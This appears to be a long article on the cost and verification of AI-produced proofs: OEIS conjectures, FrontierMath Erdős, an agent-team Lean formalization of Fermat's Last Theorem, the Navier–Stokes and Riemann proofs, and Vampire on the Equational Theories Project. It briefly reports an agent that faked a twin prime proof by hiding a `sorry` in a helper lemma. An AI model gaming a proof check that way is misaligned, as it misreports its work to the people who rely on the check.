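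The same thing happens with much easier problems. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists number sequences and conjectures about them. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 of these conjectures into Lean. To catch mistranslations, their system, AlphaProof Nexus, first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 of the conjectures (9%). In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 to general-purpose models with a simple set of tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the simpler tools.

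Adamczewski reports that the conjectures Opus settled cost $10 each on average. Most of the 345 failures probably ran to the $50 limit. If all of them did, the cost per settled conjecture, including the failures, was about $127.

Further successes would cost more. The share of conjectures settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. On that trend, raising the limit from $50 to $200 per conjecture would settle about 30 more of the 492. The 315 or so that still failed would each use another $150, so the extra successes would cost around $1,600 each.

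Even so, these prices are low for open conjectures, probably because few people had tried to prove them. The prolific mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the set. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to answer Tao's objections, and the research group Epoch AI published the first results in September 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems that met this standard.

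Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could prove or disprove the conjecture, and comparator checked the result against the trusted statement. The models had Lean with Mathlib, Python, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access or human help.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, settled none. One of the two that Astra settled was problem 126, which asks how many different primes must divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it must, in 16 hours and for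 $247.

Astra's other success was a disproof of problem 74, which took 15 hours and cost $218. The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Suppose you can remove a few lines from any finite piece of a graph and then colour the piece's points with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removals grows with the size of the piece. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

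The score depends on a correction for prices. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so the harness used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and the attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt at the real prices and removed one success, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. The failures needed no correction, because an attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed with $300. But the tool that showed Astra its remaining budget also used the wrong prices. When Astra had spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 remaining, and the model might have worked differently with the correct figure.

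Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a resolution costs about $10,000, based on a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt. The longer formula gives about $10,100, with successes averaging $232 and 33 failures per success at $300 each. The price correction also makes little difference, since the uncapped run cost about $37,000 at real prices and settled three conjectures, or about $12,000 each. The small number of successes creates much more uncertainty. Two out of 68 is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, which would put the cost per resolution between roughly $3,000 and $80,000.

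### The same conjecture several times

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts at the same conjectures, often with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. These are not part of the benchmark score, but they show how much the outcome varies:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
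| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The table is better evidence than the benchmark score that Astra is stronger than the other four models. A difference between two successes and none in 68 attempts could easily be luck. But Astra settled problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other models failed in all eight of theirs.

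After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The most expensive disproof of problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows that even a short proof can be hard to find. It states that every graph with n ≥ k points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree (a connected graph without cycles) with k points. The case k = 3 is easy, because if there are more than n/2 lines, some point must lie on two of them, and those two lines form the only tree with three points.

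Astra's proof for general k counts the same thing in two ways. Take a graph with n points and m lines. Put its points in any order and choose a position j such that a line joins the first point to the jth. There are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this, because each line can supply the first point and the jth in two ways, j can take n − 1 values, and the remaining points can go in any of (n − 2)! orders. Induction shows that if the graph does not contain the tree, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. So 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which is the conjecture. Most of the work is in the induction, but Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Two of Astra's three attempts failed to find it, probably because they never thought of counting orderings.

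The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures settled, which is over four times the estimate from the benchmark run. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or roughly $330 each. If OpenAI or Epoch AI had published only the successful attempts, readers would have concluded that Astra could settle an important open problem for a few hundred dollars.

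The $10,000 figure is also a poor guide to the cost of the next conjecture, because c/p uses one success rate for all of them. Suppose a $300 attempt settles one conjecture 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. The average success rate is 45.5%, so c/p gives about $660 per proof, but the easy conjecture costs $333 on average and the hard one $30,000. The conjectures on Epoch's list also vary in difficulty. A second run over the 68 would probably settle problems 74 and 126 again and might well settle no new ones. The $10,000 is therefore the cost per success of one run over the whole list. There is no cost estimate for the 56 conjectures that none of the 172 attempts settled.

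Many of those failures may be missed proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, including the five in the table. Many of the solutions came from the October release of 722 papers, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes. So 12 of the 63 conjectures that Astra had not settled were solved within two months. At least five of those 12 are among the 56 with repeated failures, since only seven of the 63 are outside that group. OpenAI's internal model did not work under Epoch's limits, so its results don't show what $300 would have bought. Later models may have seen these solutions in training, in which case fair comparisons will have to use the conjectures that are still open.

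Some proofs may have been missed because the system found an argument but could not write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, problem 90, whose solution took 18 pages of prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A correct argument of that kind could not be turned into a Lean proof for $300.

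### One long attempt or several short ones

Someone with $900 to spend on a conjecture can make one attempt with a $900 limit or three with $300 limits. A long attempt can build on its earlier mistakes, while a fresh attempt is less likely to be stuck on a bad idea. Long attempts are the better choice for Problems 1, 548 and 571, because a strict $300 limit would have cut off all four successful runs on them.

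Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the full AlphaProof Nexus with simpler versions on the nine Erdős statements it had settled. The simplest, a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro that revised a proof sketch using Lean's error messages, proved all nine when run 100 times on each. The full system was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The choice of problems favoured the full system, because the test excluded any that it had missed but the simple agent might have solved. AlphaProof alone and the simple agent with smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine.

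Moalla and colleagues then asked whether one longer run could replace the repetition. They ran h1, their Lean loop, with the same Gemini model on six of these problems. All three systems succeeded at least once on five of them:

| System | Success rate on the five problems | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Simple Nexus agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
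| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |

These costs again exclude searches that found no proof. When Moalla and colleagues included the failed searches, one long h1 attempt cost $138 on average for the same 82.5% success rate, while repeating h1 three times cost $202 to reach at least that rate. Including failures raises the cost of the long attempt by only 14%, far less than in the earlier examples, because most searches on these problems succeed. With p = 0.825, there are about 0.2 failures per success, compared with 33 on FrontierMath Erdős.

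The long attempt was therefore the better choice at this budget, but repeated attempts reached higher success rates with a larger one. The best split between the length and number of attempts differs between problems, and a user can't know it in advance for an unsolved problem.

AlphaProof Nexus had already solved every problem in the comparison, so the 82.5% is also not a success rate for open problems in general. h1 never solved the sixth problem, 125, and counting it as zero lowers h1's average over the six to about 69%.

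## Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem with teams of agents

The largest machine-written proofs run to millions of lines, so many agents have to write them together. The cost depends heavily on whether anyone already knows the argument. Agents formalizing a known proof translate it into Lean and fill in the steps and background theory that its human authors left out, while agents looking for a new proof have to search for an argument that may not exist. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so the agents that worked on it in August 2026 had a known argument to formalize. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs from later that year were new.

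Formalizing known mathematics used to take people years. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prove2Me* that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized one theorem of the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, took a community of volunteers and specialists about eighteen months. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London is funded from October 2024 to September 2029 and aims in that time to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

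### A textbook in a week

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (March 2026), Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues described a much faster project. Over one week, they launched about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 on a graduate textbook of algebraic combinatorics. The book has more than 500 pages, and Mathlib lacked most of its content. The agents wrote 130,000 lines of Lean and completed all 340 target definitions and theorems.

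Gloeckle and colleagues organized the agents like a software team. Some wrote formal statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, others filled in the proofs, and others reviewed each contribution for mathematical accuracy and code quality. Accepted contributions joined a single queue, where the system checked that the whole project still compiled. The queue became a bottleneck because, by the time a contribution reached the front, other agents had often changed the files it depended on.

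The agents also had trouble agreeing on definitions. They defined the same kind of partition separately in three chapters. Agents wrote two definitions of a harder map, the Bender–Knuth involution, and both were wrong. Other agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong map. Where a lemma failed, they left a counterexample in the comments and did not repair the definition.

Output tokens can be a misleading measure of cost because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. A conversation of T turns that each add m tokens therefore uses m(1 + 2 + … + T) = mT(T + 1)/2 input tokens. The agents averaged about 55 turns and together processed 83 billion input tokens and wrote 561 million output tokens. Without caching, this would have cost $430,000. At 55 turns, caching saves about 80% of the input cost, even though storing the tokens costs extra. Gloeckle and colleagues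 therefore estimate a total of about $100,000, or $300 per target, of which output tokens account for only $14,000.

Around half of the input went to agents that never resumed after a restart, mostly while Gloeckle and colleagues were still fixing the harness. They expect the same model could do the job for a third to a tenth of the price.

They also judge that $100,000 is no more than a human team's salaries would have been, but they don't show the calculation. If an expert costs $100,000 a year, the agents were cheaper as long as people would have needed more than one person-year to formalize the book, which seems likely for 500 pages of graduate mathematics.

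### How Prove2Me divides a proof

Prove2Me, a platform that Chen and colleagues built, avoids the queue by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Nobody can edit a statement after publication. A proof may import any published statement, including one that nobody has proved yet. Here is a small example of the idea:

```lean
-- a published statement that is still open
theorem even_pair (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry

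-- a finished proof that relies on it
theorem solution (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) :=
  Dvd.dvd.mul_right (even_pair n) (n + 2)
```

The file has the same structure as the fake proof of the twin prime conjecture, where an agent hid a `sorry` in a helper lemma. Prove2Me instead publicly lists the gap, `even_pair`, as an open problem that any agent can take on. When an agent proves it, the platform marks the larger theorem as proved too, and nobody has to recompile the larger proof.

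Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners, each joined to n others. Huang's theorem is that in any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, some corner is joined to at least √n others in the set. The proof rests on three facts about eigenvalues, which are numbers attached to a square table of numbers:

- A suitable table of the cube's edges, with entries 0, 1 and −1, has √n as its largest eigenvalue, repeated 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
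- If you keep only the rows and columns for 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
- The largest eigenvalue of the smaller table is at most the largest number of neighbours that any corner has within the set.

Three agents can prove these facts at the same time without reading each other's work. But if one of the statements is false, any proof that imports it is worthless. In this project, one agent imported a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The lemma lacked a condition for a boundary case, and the first agent published a corrected version, which worked.

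### Eleven days in August

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University built Prove2Me, tested whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. The early attempts failed. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the platform, reports that agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated each other's work. Those attempts contributed about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof. In the successful run, dozens of agents worked through Prove2Me from 7 to 17 August 2026.

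The agents followed a published account of the argument by Wiles and Richard Taylor. The proof only needs to cover prime exponents p of 5 or more. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for nonzero integers a, b and c. These numbers define an elliptic curve called the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Wiles's argument shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Barry Mazur supplies a condition needed by a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, which then implies that there is a modular form of a very restricted type, called weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the equation has no solution.

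Mathlib lacked most of the objects in this argument, so the agents had to build the theory as well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but the agents also adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and another human-led formalization.

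Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. These checks caught several false statements, but not always at the first review. On the last day a reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. The agents were also poor at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, and they finished it that evening.

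Prove2Me compiles each proof against only the statements it imports, so its marking the theorem as proved was not a complete check. If one proof used B to establish A and another used A to establish B, both would compile even though neither theorem would be proved. Anthropic's team recompiled every theorem and then built the whole tree as a single Lean project, which rules out such loops. Comparator confirmed that the result matched a trusted statement of the theorem, and the independent checker nanoda accepted every declaration.

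Mathlib already had the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nobody needs to audit the thousands of definitions used in the proof. If one of them were wrong, some proof that used it would probably have failed, and in any case the kernel checked that the whole chain proves the trusted statement. The textbook formalization has no single final theorem, so someone has to compare each of its 340 targets with the book.

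The failed attempts followed by a success are reasonable evidence that Prove2Me helped, but they aren't a controlled test, and Peng had a stake in both the platform and the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own projects, which used newer models as well as a new harness.

### Turning six billion tokens into dollars

Anthropic reports that the run used about six billion output tokens but does not give the cost. The model was internal, so it has no list price, and was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At $25 per million tokens, the price that Gloeckle and colleagues' figures imply for Opus 4.5, the output would cost about $150,000. At $50 per million, the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it would cost about $300,000.

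This leaves out the input, which made up 86% of the textbook's bill. If the proportion was the same here, the run would cost between $1 million and $2 million at list prices, or roughly $35 to $70 for each of the 29,511 theorems. This estimate is rough, because short, separate tasks may need much less rereading than the textbook did. It also leaves out the cost of the staff who built the harness and the machines that compiled the code.

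The agents wrote about 570 output tokens for each line of Lean, excluding generated boilerplate, compared with about 4,300 for the agents that worked on the textbook. Some of this difference comes from copying, since about a fifth of the lines in the Fermat proof files duplicate declarations found elsewhere in the project.

Smaller formalizations no longer need a large budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude Max plans for three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Chen and colleagues price such plans at roughly $200 a month, so the subscriptions cost about $600. Contributors to Prove2Me formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, which choose between uncertain options, in 13 days. The project used six agents on two subscriptions, which cost $400 in total, and produced 151,000 lines.

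The $400 for the bandits project isn't directly comparable with the $100,000 for combinatorics, because a subscription can cost much less than the same tokens at metered prices. Even at ten times the price, the bandits project would have cost only $4,000. But the books differ in difficulty, and the newer project had better models.

### The cost after the proof exists

Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, which Anthropic had asked him to review. Xena recounts that he declined to make any claims about the proof until he could see it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine of that size, or about 560 core-hours. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, that costs less than $30, but an ordinary mathematician would have difficulty getting access to such a machine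 and working without quick rebuilds after every small change.

Compilation can be expensive for larger projects. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the announcement of a Lean library that checks the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸. The library has 240 million lines, and building it took over 240,000 CPU-hours on a supercomputer, which would cost about $12,000 at the same assumed price.

The Fermat code also takes a lot of work to maintain. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess it, and Claude's counts can be compared with the published code. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 (19% of all proof files) needed individual repair. About 11,700 files set their own limits on computation, and some remove the limit entirely.

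Many of these problems arose because the agents worked in isolation, which let them work in parallel. Each agent proved its theorem without looking for shared code, so about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat another file's statement word for word. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The main theorems are also narrower than the general versions Mathlib needs. The project's "Ribet" and "Mazur" results cover only the cases used in the argument.

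Mathlib would not accept the code in this form. Over 900 files exceed its 1,500-line limit, and the published proofs have no comments. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written. With more than 2,600 contributions already waiting for review, its maintainers could hardly take on 13 million lines even if the code met its style rules.

None of this makes the theorem less certain, because the proof stays valid under the version of Lean that checked it. Maintenance matters to people who want to build on the code, and for them the Imperial project's slower, human-reviewed work on general theorems is still valuable. The agents' files could guide the people who write those general versions.

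### New results: Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is one of the few cases with public information on the resources used to find a new theorem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company began work on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, had been solved. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents running on a model that is not public.

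The agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours, about a sixth of the total time, to formalize and verify it in Lean. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens while solving the problem. That is more than 20 times as many as in the Fermat run.

Willison estimates OpenAI's costs at Astra's public rates, although the internal model may cost more or less to run. At those rates, the output tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, excluding input. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI also ran agents on the other open Millennium problems and a few more. Across all the problems, including Navier–Stokes, the agents produced 300 billion output tokens, which would cost $15 million. If Navier–Stokes was the only success, $15 million is the better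 estimate of the output cost per proof.

The rumours also make the run a weaker test of what the model can do unaided. Someone who hears that a famous problem has been solved knows that a proof can be found, which makes a large search much easier to justify.

### New results: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had found a new partial result while trying. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and also covers the generalized hypothesis, which applies to a wider family of functions. This is probably more Lean than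 people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

Nobody can yet work out a cost per proof, because Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the work took (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026). An expert also guided the work repeatedly over months, so it is evidence of what Claude and a strong mathematician can do together. The Fermat agents worked with almost no mathematical guidance, but they had a published proof to follow.

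Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct and that experts had vetted it beforehand. It also certifies that dozens of people compiled the library, that two independent tools confirmed the library proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several kernels accepted the exported proof, a plain data file that can't run hidden code.

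Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof file is 61.6 GB. The checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 threads. The version of con-leche that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected it, because it didn't support one kind of data type in the proof. A newer version accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just created con-leche when people needed it to check this proof.

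Anyone with about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space can repeat the check on the exported file without compiling the library. This is much easier than building the Fermat proof from source, and one person with a large machine can compile it for everyone else.

A prose proof would have been far harder to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The First Proof referees spent an estimated 1.5 days on each submission of up to 12 pages, or at most 8 pages a day. At that speed, one reader would need about 140 working years. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which was written by hand. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

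## Vampire and the 22 million implications of the Equational Theories Project

A symbolic prover can solve some kinds of problem without a language model, at almost no cost per proof. The Equational Theories Project posed more than 22 million algebra questions. Vampire, the superposition prover described at the start, can answer all but about a thousand of them, probably for a few hundred dollars of computing.

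### When one law implies another

A magma is a set with an operation that takes any two elements x and y and returns an element xy of the same set. Nothing else is assumed, so xy may differ from yx, and (xy)z from x(yz). A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law xy = yx. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, xy = x implies x(yx) = x, because under the first law a product always equals its left-hand element.

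A single counterexample refutes an implication. The law xx = x does not imply the commutative law, and two elements are enough to prove it. Let the operation always return its first argument. Then xx = x holds, but xy and yx differ whenever x and y do. In Lean this is very short:

```lean
example : ∃ op : Bool → Bool → Bool,
    (∀ x, op x x = x) ∧ ¬ ∀ x y, op x y = op y x :=
  ⟨fun x _ => x, by decide⟩
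```

The tactic `decide` checks every case, which is possible because `Bool` has only two elements.

Terence Tao started the project in September 2024 to see how a large group could do mathematics with machine help. It covers the 4,694 equational laws that use a binary operation at most four times, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 ordered pairs, each a possible implication from one law to another. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that volunteers had settled every pair and validated all the results in Lean by 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications are true.

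Bolan and colleagues needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of the true implications and derived the rest from those. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and swapping the two arguments of the operation turns one result into another. No algorithm can decide in every case whether one law implies another. A true implication always has a finite proof by substitution, but a false one may have only infinite counterexamples.

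### How superposition finds a proof

Superposition works by refutation, like resolution. The prover fixes an ordering on terms, roughly from simple to complicated, and uses equations to replace larger terms with smaller ones. It then looks for overlaps, which are terms that two equations can rewrite in different ways. The two results must be equal, so each overlap gives a new equation. The prover simplifies this equation using the ones it already has and keeps it unless it is redundant.

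The textbook example is proving that xx⁻¹ = e in a group, assuming only ex = x, x⁻¹x = e and (xy)z = x(yz), where e is the neutral element and x⁻¹ is the inverse of x. The negated claim is that some element a has aa⁻¹ ≠ e.

1. The term (x⁻¹x)z is an overlap between the associative law and the inverse law. Associativity turns it into x⁻¹(xz). The inverse law turns it into ez, which simplifies to z. So x⁻¹(xz) = z.
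2. The new equation overlaps with itself in the term (x⁻¹)⁻¹(x⁻¹(xz)). Applied to the whole term, it gives xz. Applied to the inner part, it gives (x⁻¹)⁻¹z. So (x⁻¹)⁻¹z = xz.
3. The term (x⁻¹)⁻¹x⁻¹ becomes xx⁻¹ by the equation from step 2 and e by the inverse law. So xx⁻¹ = e.
4. This rewrites aa⁻¹ ≠ e as e ≠ e, which is a contradiction.

The overlaps produced the inverse of an inverse, so nobody had to think of using it. A real run also derives equations that this proof never uses, and on harder problems deriving them is most of the work.

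The search can also end without a contradiction, when no overlap gives anything new. The set of equations is then saturated. Since superposition is complete, it would have found a contradiction if there were one, so the claim doesn't follow from the assumptions. The search may also never end.

### A counterexample that must be infinite

Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026) mention in *Case Study* that saturation is immediate when testing whether x = y(x(y(yy))) implies x = (xx)(x(xx)).

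The first law, read as a rewrite rule, replaces y(x(y(yy))) with x. Overlapping two copies of this rule always requires a term that contains itself, which is impossible. So there is nothing to derive, and the set is saturated from the start.

The saturated set also describes a counterexample. Its elements are the terms built from one letter a, such as a, aa and a(aa), that the rule can't shorten. The product of two elements is the two terms written side by side, shortened by the rule if it applies. This magma satisfies the first law. But the rule can't shorten a or (aa)(a(aa)), so they are different elements and the second law fails.

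The first law implies the second in every finite magma. Fix y, and let f(x) = yx and g(x) = x(y(yy)). By the first law, f(g(x)) = x for every x. On a finite set, this implies that g(f(x)) = x as well, so (yx)(y(yy)) = x, and setting x = y gives the second law. A program that looks for counterexamples by trying tables of size 2, 3, 4 and so on would therefore never find one.

### Janota's run

Vampire contains both kinds of search, superposition and a builder of finite models. Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, ran both on all 22 million pairs. He deliberately did not use transitivity, so Vampire had to settle each pair on its own. It went through the pairs with increasing limits:

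| Search | Limit per pair | Refuted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite models | 500 million instructions | 13,837,151 | 275,209 |
| Superposition | 500 million instructions | 778 | 7,895,986 |
| Finite models | 60 seconds | 16,302 | 0 |
| Superposition | 600 seconds | 36 | 2,390 |
| Finite models | 600 seconds | 28 | 0 |
| Total | | 13,854,295 | 8,173,585 |

A processor core runs 500 million instructions in a fraction of a second, and 99.9% of the pairs needed at most the two short searches.

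The 8,173,585 proofs cover every true implication between different laws in the project. The 1,062 implications that Vampire left undecided are all false, and only 310 of them need an infinite counterexample. The other 752 or so have finite counterexamples that the model builder failed to find in ten minutes. Vampire made no mistakes on the implications it decided.

Janota used a server with two 32-core AMD processors and 514 GB of memory, running 100 jobs at once. The report doesn't give a total cost, but a generous estimate of the computing time is about 5,300 core-hours. This assumes a billion instructions per second, with every search running to its limit and each later search covering only the pairs still open. At five cents per core-hour, the price assumed earlier for compiling the Fermat proof, the run would cost about $260, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per pair.

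### Why a saturated set is not yet a Lean proof

Vampire has no kernel, so its output has to be checked. Checking proofs of true implications was straightforward. Bolan and colleagues wrote Lean versions of Vampire's main inference steps, and a script turned each Vampire proof into a sequence of those steps. Finite counterexamples are even easier to check, because Lean can check the whole operation table.

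A saturated set gives Lean much less to check. It is a list of equations with a claim that no further overlap gives anything new, and that claim depends on Vampire's code and on the theorem that superposition is complete. To get a Lean refutation, someone has to turn the list into a magma, as above. Janota and colleagues describe doing this by defining the elements as terms and writing a function that rewrites each term until no rule applies. You then have to prove that the rewriting always stops and that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and from this that the magma satisfies the original law.

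For the pair above, all of that fits in a paragraph because the single rule always shortens the term. In another of their examples, Vampire introduced five new symbols and ended with 16 rules.

Janota and colleagues looked at 817 implications that Vampire had refuted by saturation. Longer searches found finite counterexamples for 513, leaving 304. The team changed Vampire and E, another superposition prover, to print the saturated sets as rewrite rules. In 261 of the 304 cases, every rule had a fixed direction, and outside tools produced certificates that rewriting always terminates with a unique result. A checker verified in Isabelle can confirm these certificates. This is strong evidence that Vampire's saturations are right, but it isn't a Lean proof that the implications fail.

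People had to build the hardest counterexamples themselves. Bolan and colleagues needed special constructions for about two dozen pairs, and the most difficult of these took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

### Language models on the same implications

Language models played a small part in the project. Bolan and colleagues found them useful for writing code, but on most of the difficult pairs the models suggested nothing the participants hadn't already thought of. Tao wrote on his blog in December 2025 that modern AI could settle many of the implications, but that the older provers were "far cheaper to run" and already handled most of the same ones (quoted in Brox 2025, *Employing the newest AI tools*).

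Much of the project predates the reasoning models of 2025, so Tao's remark partly reflects when the work was done. Tests from the following year are more informative. In March 2026, Tao announced a competition in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a post on his blog What's new. He reported that frontier models could settle many of the problems but were expensive, while small, cheap models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

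In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 400 of the harder problems. The model only had to answer true or false. It was right 59.75% of the time and tended strongly to answer "true", recognizing 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones. After trying more than 40 prompts, Cázares found one that raised the score to 79.25%, but on the competition's official benchmark the same prompt did worse than no prompt. The best of the 25 models in that benchmark scored 90.2% on hard problems without extra help.

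The advice in these prompts included a list of small counterexamples to try. Finite search is not complete for false implications, as the pair in the previous example proves, although Cázares's paper describes it as complete.

Each answer cost between half a cent and one cent. At that price, asking about all 22 million pairs would cost $110,000 to $220,000, hundreds of times the estimate for Vampire, and the answers would come without proofs. This comparison is a little unfair, since nobody needs to ask about every pair separately. But proving only the 10,657 key implications with a language model, at $1 each, would still cost about 40 times as much as Vampire's whole run. The $1 figure is roughly what h1 cost per Putnam problem with a cheap model, and these proofs might well cost less.

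The SAIR foundation runs the competition, and its *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* gives the rules. In the second stage, a program has up to an hour per problem in the main track to return a Lean proof or counterexample, and it may call a language model. The solver in *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) combines superposition with searches for several types of counterexample. Lean accepted its answers to all 1,889 public problems, and the solver made no model calls. Their own superposition program found most of the proofs within six seconds. They developed the solver on public problems, so we can't tell from this result how it would do on the hidden ones.

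Kissas (2026) reports that another entry, Rózsa, did take the official test, settling 199 of the 200 hidden problems and coming sixth. Rózsa also searches by fixed rules but can fall back on a language model, so its score alone is weaker evidence that symbolic search was enough. Its main weakness was with infinite counterexamples.

Bolan and colleagues trained a small neural network on 60% of the pairs of equations, and it predicted 99.7% of the held-out answers correctly. With only 1% of the pairs for training, it still got 99.3% right. An error rate of 0.3% would mean about 66,000 wrong answers over the whole set, so the predictions can't replace proofs, but they could be used to decide whether a prover should look for a proof or a counterexample first.

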